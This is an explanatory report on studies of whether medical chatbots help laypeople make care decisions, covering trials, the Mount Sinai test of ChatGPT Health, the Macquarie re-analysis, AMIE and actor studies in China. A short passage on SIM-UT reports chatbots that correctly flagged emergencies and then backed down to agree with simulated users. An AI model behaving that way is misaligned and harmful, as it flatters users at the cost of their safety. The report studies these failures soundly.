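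To show that two tools are equally good for practical purposes, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore. If they choose five percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie between five points worse and five points better. With scores around 50% and one answer per person, this takes at least 770 people in each group, even if the two scores are identical.

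### The DeepSeek trial in China

A trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology is large enough to meet that standard. Its registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 adults in mainland China. The trial ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025, according to the same registration on AI Analytics. It is complete, but its results do not appear to be public as of December 2026.

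Each participant read one of 48 short scenarios. They listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood, then chose between immediate care, seeing a doctor within a day, seeing one within a week, and managing at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a search engine or a DeepSeek LLM (V3 or R1). Participants then listed causes and chose a level of care again.

If the two groups are about the same size, the interval for the difference between their final scores would extend only about 2.5 points either way. The trial could therefore detect a modest benefit that the Oxford trial might have missed, or provide good evidence that the two methods are about equally useful.

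Recording people's answers before and after they use each tool also lets researchers count how many people it corrected and how many it misled. A tool that corrected 10% of users and misled another 10% would leave the overall score unchanged, as would a tool that changed nobody's mind.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek V3 and R1, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 on the scenarios without users, and gave the scenarios to 33 experienced general physicians. They can compare people using DeepSeek, DeepSeek alone and doctors on the same cases. R1 is a reasoning model, a type the Oxford trial did not include. If the researchers report the results for R1 and V3 separately, they could show whether a reasoning model's advice is more useful to the public, although the registration doesn't specify how they decided which model each person used.

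The time limits for excluding participants could favour DeepSeek. The researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group, but under six in the LLM group. The longer limit may be reasonable, since a chatbot conversation may take longer and very quick answers are often careless. But it could also remove hurried DeepSeek users who made poor decisions, while equally hurried people stayed in the search group. An analysis that includes everyone would show whether the exclusions affected the result.

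The registration describes the comparison as conventional internet search but does not specify whether the search pages included AI summaries. Participants had a record of careful work on an online survey platform, so they may have read the tools' answers more closely than most people would.

### Trials with newer models

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured laypeople's medical decisions with GPT-5 or a later model. Kopka and Feufel, who tested their prompts without users, write that future studies must evaluate how the output affects users' decisions.

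*SymptomAI* (2026) reports a study in which researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom chatbot, to test whether instructions to ask follow-up questions made its list of possible diagnoses more accurate. The study measured the chatbot's accuracy in conversations with real people, but not what those people then decided to do, so despite its size it doesn't show whether people decide better with a chatbot.

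The closest evidence on whether people follow a recent model's advice comes from outside medicine. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people took part in an experiment on how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The decision was binding if they won. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some didn't discuss it at all. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how they split the money.

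Choosing how much to give away depends on a person's values, while someone with chest pain wants to know a fact. People may be much more willing to follow a chatbot on factual questions. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that people who like a newer chatbot's advice will act on it.

A trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences is more directly relevant, although it uses GPT-4o. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* has a planned enrollment of 220, with recruitment from July 2026 and completion expected in July 2027. One group will use standard GPT-4o, and the other will use a version instructed to ask targeted questions before offering any advice, then give the possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each, and a recommended level of care with brief reasons.

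This design addresses both of the main problems in the Oxford trial. The questions should bring out missing facts, and the fixed layout should make the advice easier to identify. Because the researchers change both at once, a better score wouldn't show which change was responsible. But it would show that people can make better decisions with the same underlying model, which would be strong evidence that a chatbot's design matters as well as its medical knowledge.

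Both groups may also use their usual sources, including web search. In the registration, the researchers plan to block AI summaries for the control group but don't mention blocking them for the other group. If only one group can see the summaries, they could account for part of any difference. The trial is also small, with 110 people in each group and one answer per person. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups would extend about 13 percentage points either way, so a useful improvement of five or ten points could easily go undetected.

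## Whether products built for health do better

Participants in the Oxford trial used models through basic programming interfaces, without the features a dedicated health product can add. These include access to the user's medical records, memory of earlier conversations, instructions written for health questions, a structured questionnaire, or a way to book a doctor's appointment. Any of these could help more of the model's good advice reach the user, so the Oxford result may not apply to such products.

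No published study appears to have measured whether people make better decisions with OpenAI's health product, the best-known chatbot built for health. Researchers have tested only its advice on written scenarios. It did about as well as general models in those scenarios, sent most people with harmless complaints to a doctor, and usually failed to send a patient with a serious asthma attack to hospital.

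### What the additions could change

Medical records help mainly by supplying facts that users don't think to mention. When Hua and colleagues tested chatbots with a simulated patient who was vomiting, the chatbots rarely found out that the patient had diabetes. A chatbot connected to the patient's records could have found the diagnosis and the insulin prescription without asking, but the records wouldn't have shown that the patient had skipped an injection. Records would have added almost nothing for the student with the headache in the Oxford study, because the important fact was how the pain had started that evening.

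A memory of earlier conversations has the same strength and the same limit. It can supply a long-term illness but not a new symptom.

Health-specific instructions can affect a model's judgment as well as its questions and the layout of its answers. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, researchers at Macquarie University told general models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of care in 90.0% of 60 cases and GPT-5.4 in 88.3%, the two highest scores in the study. The researchers ran this test only once, and the Berlin prompts, which had a similar purpose, did not help GPT-5.2.

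Structured questions are the main feature of symptom checkers such as Ada, whose advice improved people's choices in the Berlin trial. A link to a clinician helps later, when someone has accepted that they need a doctor and has to find one. It can't correct bad advice, and it may speed up a bad decision if the chatbot books a routine appointment for an emergency.

### From ChatGPT Health to Health in ChatGPT

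OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 for a small group of early users, with a waiting list for everyone else. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as a separate space within ChatGPT with its own memory. Users could connect Apple Health, apps such as MyFitnessPal and, in the United States, their medical records. They could also write instructions that applied only to health conversations, for example to change how ChatGPT framed its replies or to have it avoid sensitive topics. Over two years, more than 260 doctors had given OpenAI feedback on its models' answers, including on how urgently to recommend seeing a clinician.

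OpenAI also stated that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But many people consult chatbots when deciding whether to seek care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots' triage advice, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

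People with access to the separate space still had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI began a wider release, as Health in ChatGPT, to adults in the United States on free and paid plans. Users can now let ChatGPT draw on their connected information in any conversation. By default, it asks permission each time.

This change may do more than any new source of data to bring out relevant facts, because a medical record helps only if the chatbot uses it in the conversation. Someone with diabetes who mentions vomiting while asking for a recipe could now get a reply that takes the diabetes into account. People who never connect their records, or who refuse permission, still have to supply the facts themselves.

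Connected data can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that a record may still list a medication the user has stopped taking, and asks users to correct such details. ChatGPT can create memories from health conversations but not directly from connected records.

The product has fewer features that could improve uptake. According to OpenAI, it can explain a doctor's note in plain language, compare a new test result with earlier ones and prepare questions for an appointment. These features may help people understand their health, but they don't ensure that someone with an urgent problem notices the recommendation that matters. In the Oxford trial, at least as much correct advice was lost at uptake as at elicitation, so a product that mainly improves elicitation addresses at most half of the problem.

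More information helps only if the model interprets it properly. In January 2026 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health, which graded his heart health an F, according to his column republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His doctor disagreed, saying his risk of a heart attack was very low, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called the grade "baseless". This was one person's experience with an early version, but the error arose from the kind of data the product was built to use.

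### Other consumer products

Soon after ChatGPT Health, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which has similar capabilities, according to eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios*. Amazon also has a consumer health tool. Neither company appears to have published evidence on whether its users make better decisions.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's health AI team, tests what can go wrong when a chatbot can act as well as talk. The team gave ten general models 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments, managing prescriptions and arranging video consultations. Each model talked to simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios, and a panel of LLMs scored the conversations against 102 criteria that clinicians helped develop.

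The pass rate for triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. A common failure was carrying out an administrative request without asking about symptoms, so a patient could get an appointment without the model checking whether they could safely wait. Vatanparvar and colleagues tested all the models in the same standard set-up, not in Amazon's own product, and no human patients took part.

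Symptom checkers have more evidence from real users. The Symptomate study, *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, recorded what users said they would do next, but not what they did. In a summary for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, Xi (2026) describes a study by Cotte and colleagues that also looked at the care patients received. It found that patients were less uncertain after using an AI symptom-assessment platform and made more appropriate use of health services. ChatGPT Health lacks this kind of evidence. However, a change after using a tool doesn't show that it works better than a search engine, and a platform built to assess symptoms is a different product from a general chatbot with records attached.

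### The Mount Sinai test

The first independent test of ChatGPT Health ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after the product's launch. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests, heart rate and examination findings, for a total of 60 cases.

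The researchers ran every case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions combined four details:

- whether the patient was Black or white
- whether the patient was a man or a woman
- whether friends or family had played the symptoms down
- whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance or transport

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department now. Three doctors set the right answers using clinical guidelines. Half of the cases had one right answer, and the other half were borderline, with two neighbouring answers acceptable.

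The researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Each response came from a new conversation. The test therefore excluded records, memory and follow-up questions, which are most of what distinguishes the product from an ordinary chatbot. It mainly measured the underlying model, which the researchers logged as a version of GPT-5 mini.

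The table shows the results for cases with a single right answer.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to an emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

In borderline cases, about 96% of responses were acceptable.

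#### Harmless complaints

The Berlin researchers also found over-triage in ChatGPT's general models. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care for 34.4% of the harmless complaints when it had test results and vital signs, and for 95.3% when it had only symptoms and history. Most people at home have no test results for a new complaint, so the higher figure is probably closer to what they would get.

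Some of these errors are debatable. Bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult, one of only four harmless complaints, accounted for 31 of the 83 errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues list that case as haemorrhoids "vs colorectal concern", so advice to see a doctor is hard to call a serious mistake.

#### Emergencies

The 51.6% figure, which press reports rounded to 52%, is 33 of 64 responses. The 64 cover only two illnesses, each presented in two versions under 16 test conditions. In all 33, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

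| | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 missed | 15 of 16 missed |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 missed | 0 of 16 missed |

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. Measurements showed low oxygen, weak airflow and slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which together suggest the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often noted these signs but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

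According to the journal's published review file, a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies. In response, the researchers added cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. In all 128 responses to these cases, ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to an emergency department. Pooling these responses with the original 64 lowers the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%.

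Each percentage depends on which illnesses the researchers included, so neither is a general rate for emergencies. The added tests also took place on 27 January, when the product may have been running a different version of the model. The results do support the narrower conclusion that ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable symptoms but often missed one in which the danger was how the illness was likely to progress.

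The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 conditions hardly changed most answers, so the 960 tests of the product were not really separate. The evidence on emergencies is closer to two cases than to 64.

#### When more data reassures too much

Including measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% on the cases with a single right answer. This is encouraging for a product that connects to medical records, but the scenarios supplied measurements taken during the current illness, and a real record may have only last year's.

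In the ketoacidosis case, however, all five misses came when ChatGPT Health had blood results. It recognised early ketoacidosis, which needs emergency treatment, but described normal potassium or stable vital signs as reassuring. When it had only the symptoms, it told the patient to go to hospital every time.

Something similar happened with a safeguard for people at risk of suicide. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show them a banner with a crisis line's number. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, although the risk was the same. When the researchers extended the test to seven scenarios in two versions each, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that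 the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The results look more erratic than inverted, since most scenarios never triggered the banner, whether or not the patient had described a method.

These numbers are small, and in another scenario the banner appeared more often with normal test results. But they suggest that connecting records could make a product's advice worse in some dangerous cases, even if it improves the average answer.

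### When relatives play symptoms down

Press coverage of the study often mentioned that ChatGPT Health's advice changed when friends or family played down the symptoms. Psychologists call this anchoring, when an early suggestion shifts later judgments towards it. The published odds ratio for this effect is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without such a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, so the rate was four times as high, not almost twelve times. The odds ratio calculated directly from those counts is about 4.5. The published odds ratio is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same case, and answers shifted far more easily in some cases than in others.

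Of the 40 departures, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 were towards more urgent care. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the least urgent level that the doctors considered safe.

The remark made no clear difference in the more urgent cases with a single right answer. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13.4% of them with the remark and 17.9% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) reported that friends and family easily swayed the product's advice. The data show that a relative's opinion could change a close decision, but not that it led to dangerous advice.

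The patient's race, sex and access to care had no significant effect, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out important differences. For race, the interval ran from half the odds of under-triage for Black patients to more than seven times the odds.

### OpenAI's reply and the authors' answer

OpenAI welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how ChatGPT Health is meant to work. A spokesperson told Digital Health Insights that the product is for conversations of several turns, in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. Gizmodo reported that such questions can change the assessment of risk.

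The researchers acknowledged this but replied that their scenarios gave the product clear and complete information. They argued that if it under-triages emergencies even then, it is unlikely to do better when real patients leave things out or contradict themselves.

This answer is persuasive for the asthma case with measurements. ChatGPT Health already had the patient's oxygen level, breathing rate, airflow and blood gases, yet it chose the wrong level of care 13 times out of 16. Asking more questions probably would not have helped. The problem was judgment, as it was for the Oxford models when they had the full scenario.

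The answer is weaker for cases without measurements. With a harmless complaint, a few good questions could rule out the dangerous explanations, so the 95.3% rate of over-triage might fall in a real conversation. The researchers told peer reviewers that they had not tried any other wording of the prompt, so their data can't show how much asking questions would change the rate.

Conversation can also make advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three health chatbots built for real use: one for hearing problems in South Africa, one for diabetes and lifestyle coaching in Kenya, and one for a respiratory programme in India. Simulated users, modelled on the people each service was for, held conversations of several turns with them. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies and then backed down. A single-message test would have counted the first reply as a success. User ratings might not have revealed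 the problem either, because people may well prefer a chatbot that agrees they can stay at home. The teams corrected these failures before releasing the revised safeguards or expanding existing services.

So OpenAI is right that a single message is a poor test of a conversational product, but a test with more messages would not necessarily produce a better score.

### The Macquarie re-examination

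The Macquarie researchers asked how much of the 51.6% came from the test itself. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so they ran general models and took ChatGPT Health's answers from the Mount Sinai team's published data.

#### One miss in four

The Macquarie researchers used one plain version of each case instead of all 16 conditions. In that version, the patient was a white man with no dismissive relatives and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies in their plain versions, the asthma attack with measurements.

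ChatGPT Health's rate of one in four is lower than 51.6% partly because of luck. It missed the emergency in 15 of the 16 versions of the asthma case without measurements, and the only version it got right happened to be the plain one. Across both asthma cases, it was wrong in 28 of 32 responses. The one-in-four rate is the right one to compare with models that saw only the plain versions, but it is a poor guide to how reliably the product recognises asthma emergencies.

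On the plain versions of the 60 cases, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of care 80.0% of the time. Six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 81.8% with the same prompt. With only 60 cases, ChatGPT Health's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the difference is too small to show which did better.

The prompt prevented ChatGPT Health from using its health features, so this result doesn't show that they are useless. The general models also differed from the one behind the product, and several were larger or newer. But the comparison provides no evidence that OpenAI's work with doctors had made ChatGPT Health better at triage than an ordinary chatbot.

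#### One letter or a written answer

In their first study, the researchers wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each of two formats. When GPT-5.2 had to choose one of four lettered options, it chose the emergency department 4 times. When it could write freely, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

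For three of the models, a test that recorded only letters would have shown a dangerous failure even though the written advice was sound. But the result did not hold for other prompts. When the researchers used Mount Sinai's exact wording for the asthma case without measurements, GPT-5.2, which had failed with letters, chose the emergency department in all 16 versions, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had passed, did so in only 7.

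The second study was a closer replication. The Macquarie researchers had each of the 60 Mount Sinai cases rewritten as a message a patient might send, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites. Six models answered both versions, sometimes with a single letter and sometimes in free text. Two LLMs converted the free-text answers into letters.

| | Acceptable level of care, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
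|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, written answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message, answer with a letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message, written answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, written answers to patients' messages scored lowest. Their rate of under-triage in emergencies was about the same as the widely reported rate for ChatGPT Health. The researchers had argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they now withdraw that as a general claim.

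#### What the written answers contained

The 50.0% figure needs the same scrutiny as the 51.6%. The LLM judges classed every written answer that counted as a miss as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the advice was usually more urgent. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get medical care the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges scored only the main recommendation, not the conditions attached to it.

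A keyword search found such conditional advice in 60% of the written answers, and 37% included at least one question for the patient. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the model could revise its advice, but a test that stops after one message counts the first answer as final.

This is a good reason to think that the models' advice was safer than the scores suggest. But conditional advice is harder for patients to use, because they have to read to the end, understand the conditions, take a measurement and act on it. The Oxford participants often missed correct suggestions, and people in Google's interviews skimmed long replies. A patient who needs care could therefore stay home even after getting an answer that a doctor would consider safe.

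#### Whether the asthma attack was an emergency

The doctor who reviewed answers for the Macquarie team did not agree that the patient in the asthma cases needed an emergency department immediately. If that doctor is right, 28 of the 33 missed emergencies were not errors, and the only remaining misses are 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses.

Mount Sinai's position is stronger for the version with measurements, because asthma guidelines treat that combination of raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and weak airflow as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. The other version removes those measurements but keeps the same right answer, even though a patient who can speak normally after four doses from an inhaler might reasonably be told to see a doctor that day.

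The answer format is unlikely to explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses. In the examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, the written explanation generally matched the letter the product chose. In one, ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening" and needed prompt medical reassessment. But the explanation was limited to 150 words and came from the same restrictive prompt, so a conversation without those limits might have gone differently.

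### Evidence on the current product

The version Mount Sinai tested is long out of date. Health in ChatGPT launched in July with the newer GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, and no independent test of that release appears to be public as of December 2026.

Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, said at a briefing that the latest GPT-5 models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should. She said they also avoid sending people to emergency care unnecessarily 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

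If those rates held among real users, they would be a very large improvement on the Mount Sinai results. The chatbot would still raise many false alarms, because most health questions are not emergencies. Suppose that 1 in 100 users needs emergency care. Out of 10,000 users, the chatbot would send 99 of the 100 with emergencies to hospital. It would also send 1% of the other 9,900, which is another 99 people, so half of those it sent would not need to go.

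The figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and the report of the briefing gives no details of the cases. The Mount Sinai and Macquarie studies show that the results of such tests can depend on which emergencies they include and how they score conditional advice. The claim also covers only emergency care, so a chatbot could meet both standards and still send everyone with a cold to a GP unnecessarily.

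Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's network of doctors, told reporters that the company now also tests its models with connected health data. Fierce Healthcare gives no figures from those tests, which would show whether records improve the advice. The same article mentions a lawsuit by a Florida man who says ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. He wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. The events took place in 2025, before ChatGPT Health existed, so the case is not evidence about how well its features work.

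A better test of the advice would let the product ask questions. The Macquarie researchers propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that every model gets the same facts if it asks for them. *CARE-Bench* also argues for revealing information in stages, because a single message can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice when the patient mentions something alarming. Testers could then run the same model with and without connected records to isolate the records' effect.

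Even that would measure only standalone accuracy. The Mount Sinai and Macquarie studies had no human users, so they neither replicate nor contradict the Oxford trial. To find out whether a health product helps people decide, researchers would have to give some people the product and others a general chatbot or a search engine, then compare what the two groups chose to do. Written scenarios would suit such a trial poorly, because participants acting out an invented illness have no medical records of it to connect.

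## Whether results from written scenarios hold for people who are ill

The Oxford participants acted out illnesses they did not have. In the New York Times report that The Star reprinted, Ethan Goh, who leads Stanford University's AI Research and Science Evaluation Network, objected that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they ask about their own health.

This objection doesn't affect every result of the trial. The models often chose the wrong level of care even when given the full scenarios, in a test that didn't involve participants. But how people behave does affect how much relevant information the models fail to get from them and how much of the models' advice they fail to use.

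Studies of people with real symptoms suggest that they too leave out important facts unless a chatbot asks for them. There is much less evidence on whether they recognise and follow good advice, and the most reassuring study took place under a doctor's supervision.

### What a real illness could change

Someone who is ill has some advantages over someone reading a scenario. They can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover and check things such as their temperature. They also have a strong reason to read the reply carefully and keep asking questions, whereas the Oxford participants' health did not depend on the answer.

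But patients have to notice their own symptoms and put them into words, whereas a scenario supplies the description. The headache scenario includes the detail that it hurts to look down. A real student might not have tried looking down, or might have blamed a stiff neck on hours of revision.

Illness can also make people worse at describing what is wrong. Pain and fear make it hard to think, and a brain haemorrhage or meningitis can cause confusion. People who dread a diagnosis may play down the symptoms that point to it, then accept the most reassuring of the chatbot's suggestions.

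Most of these effects would also apply to search. The trial's main result is a comparison between groups, so it would be misleading only if illness changed how well people use chatbots more than how well they use search engines. One reason to expect this is that a chatbot can ask questions, and if it does, a patient's ability to answer them can improve its advice more than it would improve search results.

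### People describing their own symptoms

*SymptomAI*, the study of Fitbit app users, tested the effect of having a chatbot question people about their own symptoms. One of its five chatbots was Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no instructions, so users decided what to mention, much as the Oxford participants did. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

The researchers compared these lists with the diagnoses participants said a clinician had given them. The four interviewing chatbots included the right diagnosis in their top five about 75% of the time. The researchers report that this was 27.6% higher than for the chatbot without interview instructions. If they mean percentage points, that chatbot's top five included the right diagnosis about 47% of the time; if they mean a relative difference, the figure is about 59%.

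People with real symptoms left out facts that a chatbot could obtain by asking. This is good evidence that the same problem in the Oxford trial did not arise only because the cases were invented. Whether a chatbot asked questions seemed to matter more than which ones it asked. Chatbots that worked through the standard questions doctors learn in training were right 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own were right 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

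The chatbots also made good use of what people told them. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbots did, although the clinicians could not ask questions or examine anyone.

Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis. Some may already have had that diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which would have helped them pick out the relevant ones. People in an emergency are also unlikely to join a study in a fitness app.

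### AMIE in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients of a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, each patient completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment.

The patients were adults with a single main complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. They had to speak English and own a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. About half the participants were under 50, while more than half of the practice's urgent appointments in that period were for people over 60.

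Even this screening sometimes missed the real problem. Two other people started the conversation but could not continue in the study because one wanted to discuss pregnancy and the other mental health, although the clinic had recorded different reasons for their appointments. Someone acting out a written scenario has no such unrecorded concern.

AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. During a conversation it keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose its questions. Before it suggests any diagnosis, it summarises the information it has gathered and asks the patient to correct it, which gives patients a second chance to mention something they left out.

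#### How complete the histories were

Panels of three doctors rated each conversation afterwards. The table covers the 98 patients who went on to attend their appointment.

| Part of the history | Favourable | Borderline | Unfavourable | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 96 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Past illnesses | 91 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medication | 90 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
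| Family history | 48 | 3 | 4 | 43 |

Family history was the weakest part, although the doctors considered leaving it out acceptable in the 43 conversations they did not rate. These results are much better than those the general chatbots achieved with simulated patients. But the doctors were judging transcripts, so they could see whether AMIE had asked about medication but not whether the patient had forgotten to mention a drug.

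#### How accurate the diagnoses were

Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers established a final diagnosis from the patient's medical record. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The match was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and was its first suggestion in 56%.

In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's list first. AMIE could therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that matched its list. Its accuracy was somewhat lower, but still high, in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis.

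Doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They considered the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's conversation.

For someone using a chatbot alone, the 56% figure matters more than the 90%. A correct diagnosis listed fifth helps a doctor who can rule out the first four, but the Oxford participants struggled to choose when given only about two suggestions. AMIE's confidence would not have helped patients choose, because it rose during conversations whether or not AMIE reached the right diagnosis.

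### With a doctor watching, and alone at home

A doctor watched each AMIE conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. Afterwards, the same doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. No doctor had to stop a conversation. This is encouraging, but even if none of 100 conversations has to be stopped, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

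The supervising doctors made remarks to three patients. One doctor asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and another explained when a patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a patient's past operation was still to come. The first patient turned out not to have an emergency, but someone using AMIE at home would not have had the extra check or warning.

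Brodeur and colleagues also reported that 98 of the 100 patients who completed the conversation attended their appointment. Of the other two, one had recovered and one was outside Massachusetts, so state law did not allow the planned video or phone appointment. Both later saw their doctor and came to no harm.

This shows that AMIE did not put many people off going to a doctor, but not that it helps people decide whether to go. Deciding how urgently to seek care was half of the task in the Oxford trial, whereas these patients had already booked appointments, and AMIE presented its suggestions as topics to discuss there. None of them needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in a real patient.

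The study had no comparison group, so it also can't show whether patients understood their illness better than they would have after an internet search. Clinicians who had read the conversation found it helpful in 75% of the cases for which they completed a survey. That is good evidence for using such a system to prepare a doctor, but a patient using one at home doesn't have a doctor's judgment to rely on.

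Real patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Unlike actors, who have nothing private to protect, patients who doubt a chatbot's confidentiality have a reason to withhold information.

### Trained actors in China

*Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* describes a field experiment in which actors presented the same cases to chatbots and to primary care doctors in Henan province. The actors had learned a script for either asthma or unstable angina, a type of chest pain that can precede a heart attack. The chatbots were DeepSeek R1 and ChatGPT with GPT-4o.

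The researchers checked each consultation against a list of questions and tests that a good doctor would cover, some of which they marked as essential. In the table, "about" marks estimates made by adding the reported difference between doctors and chatbots to the doctors' score.

| | Doctors | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of full checklist covered | 25.9% | about 41% | about 48% |
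| Share of essential items covered | 40.5% | about 54% | about 62% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere in the answer | 30.6% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Correct diagnosis given first | 30.6% | 76.2% | 87.5% |
| Suitable medication among those suggested | 35.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Unsuitable medication suggested | 23.4% | about 70% | about 62% |
| Unnecessary test suggested | 33.1% | about 77% | about 81% |

The chatbots were far better at diagnosis, partly because they asked better questions. They asked whether the chest pain spread, an important sign of heart trouble, in more than 80% of angina consultations, compared with 17% for the doctors. The doctors did especially badly on asthma, which they diagnosed in 4.8% of visits. None of them ordered a lung function test, perhaps because small clinics lack the equipment, while the chatbots nearly always recommended one.

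The chatbots always suggested a suitable treatment, but they also suggested far too many drugs. The doctors prescribed an average of 0.66 drugs per visit, while the chatbots suggested about eight. The actors may have encouraged this. In the published sample consultation, DeepSeek had already suggested several drugs when the actor asked for medication recommendations, and it replied with a longer list. DeepSeek warned that a doctor should confirm the drugs first, so its suggestions were not equivalent to prescriptions, but a patient who bought them anyway could be harmed.

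These doctors are also a weak benchmark for other countries. A chatbot might add little where people can easily see a well-trained GP, even if it does much better than a clinic where seven in ten diagnoses are wrong or missing.

#### What the scripts remove

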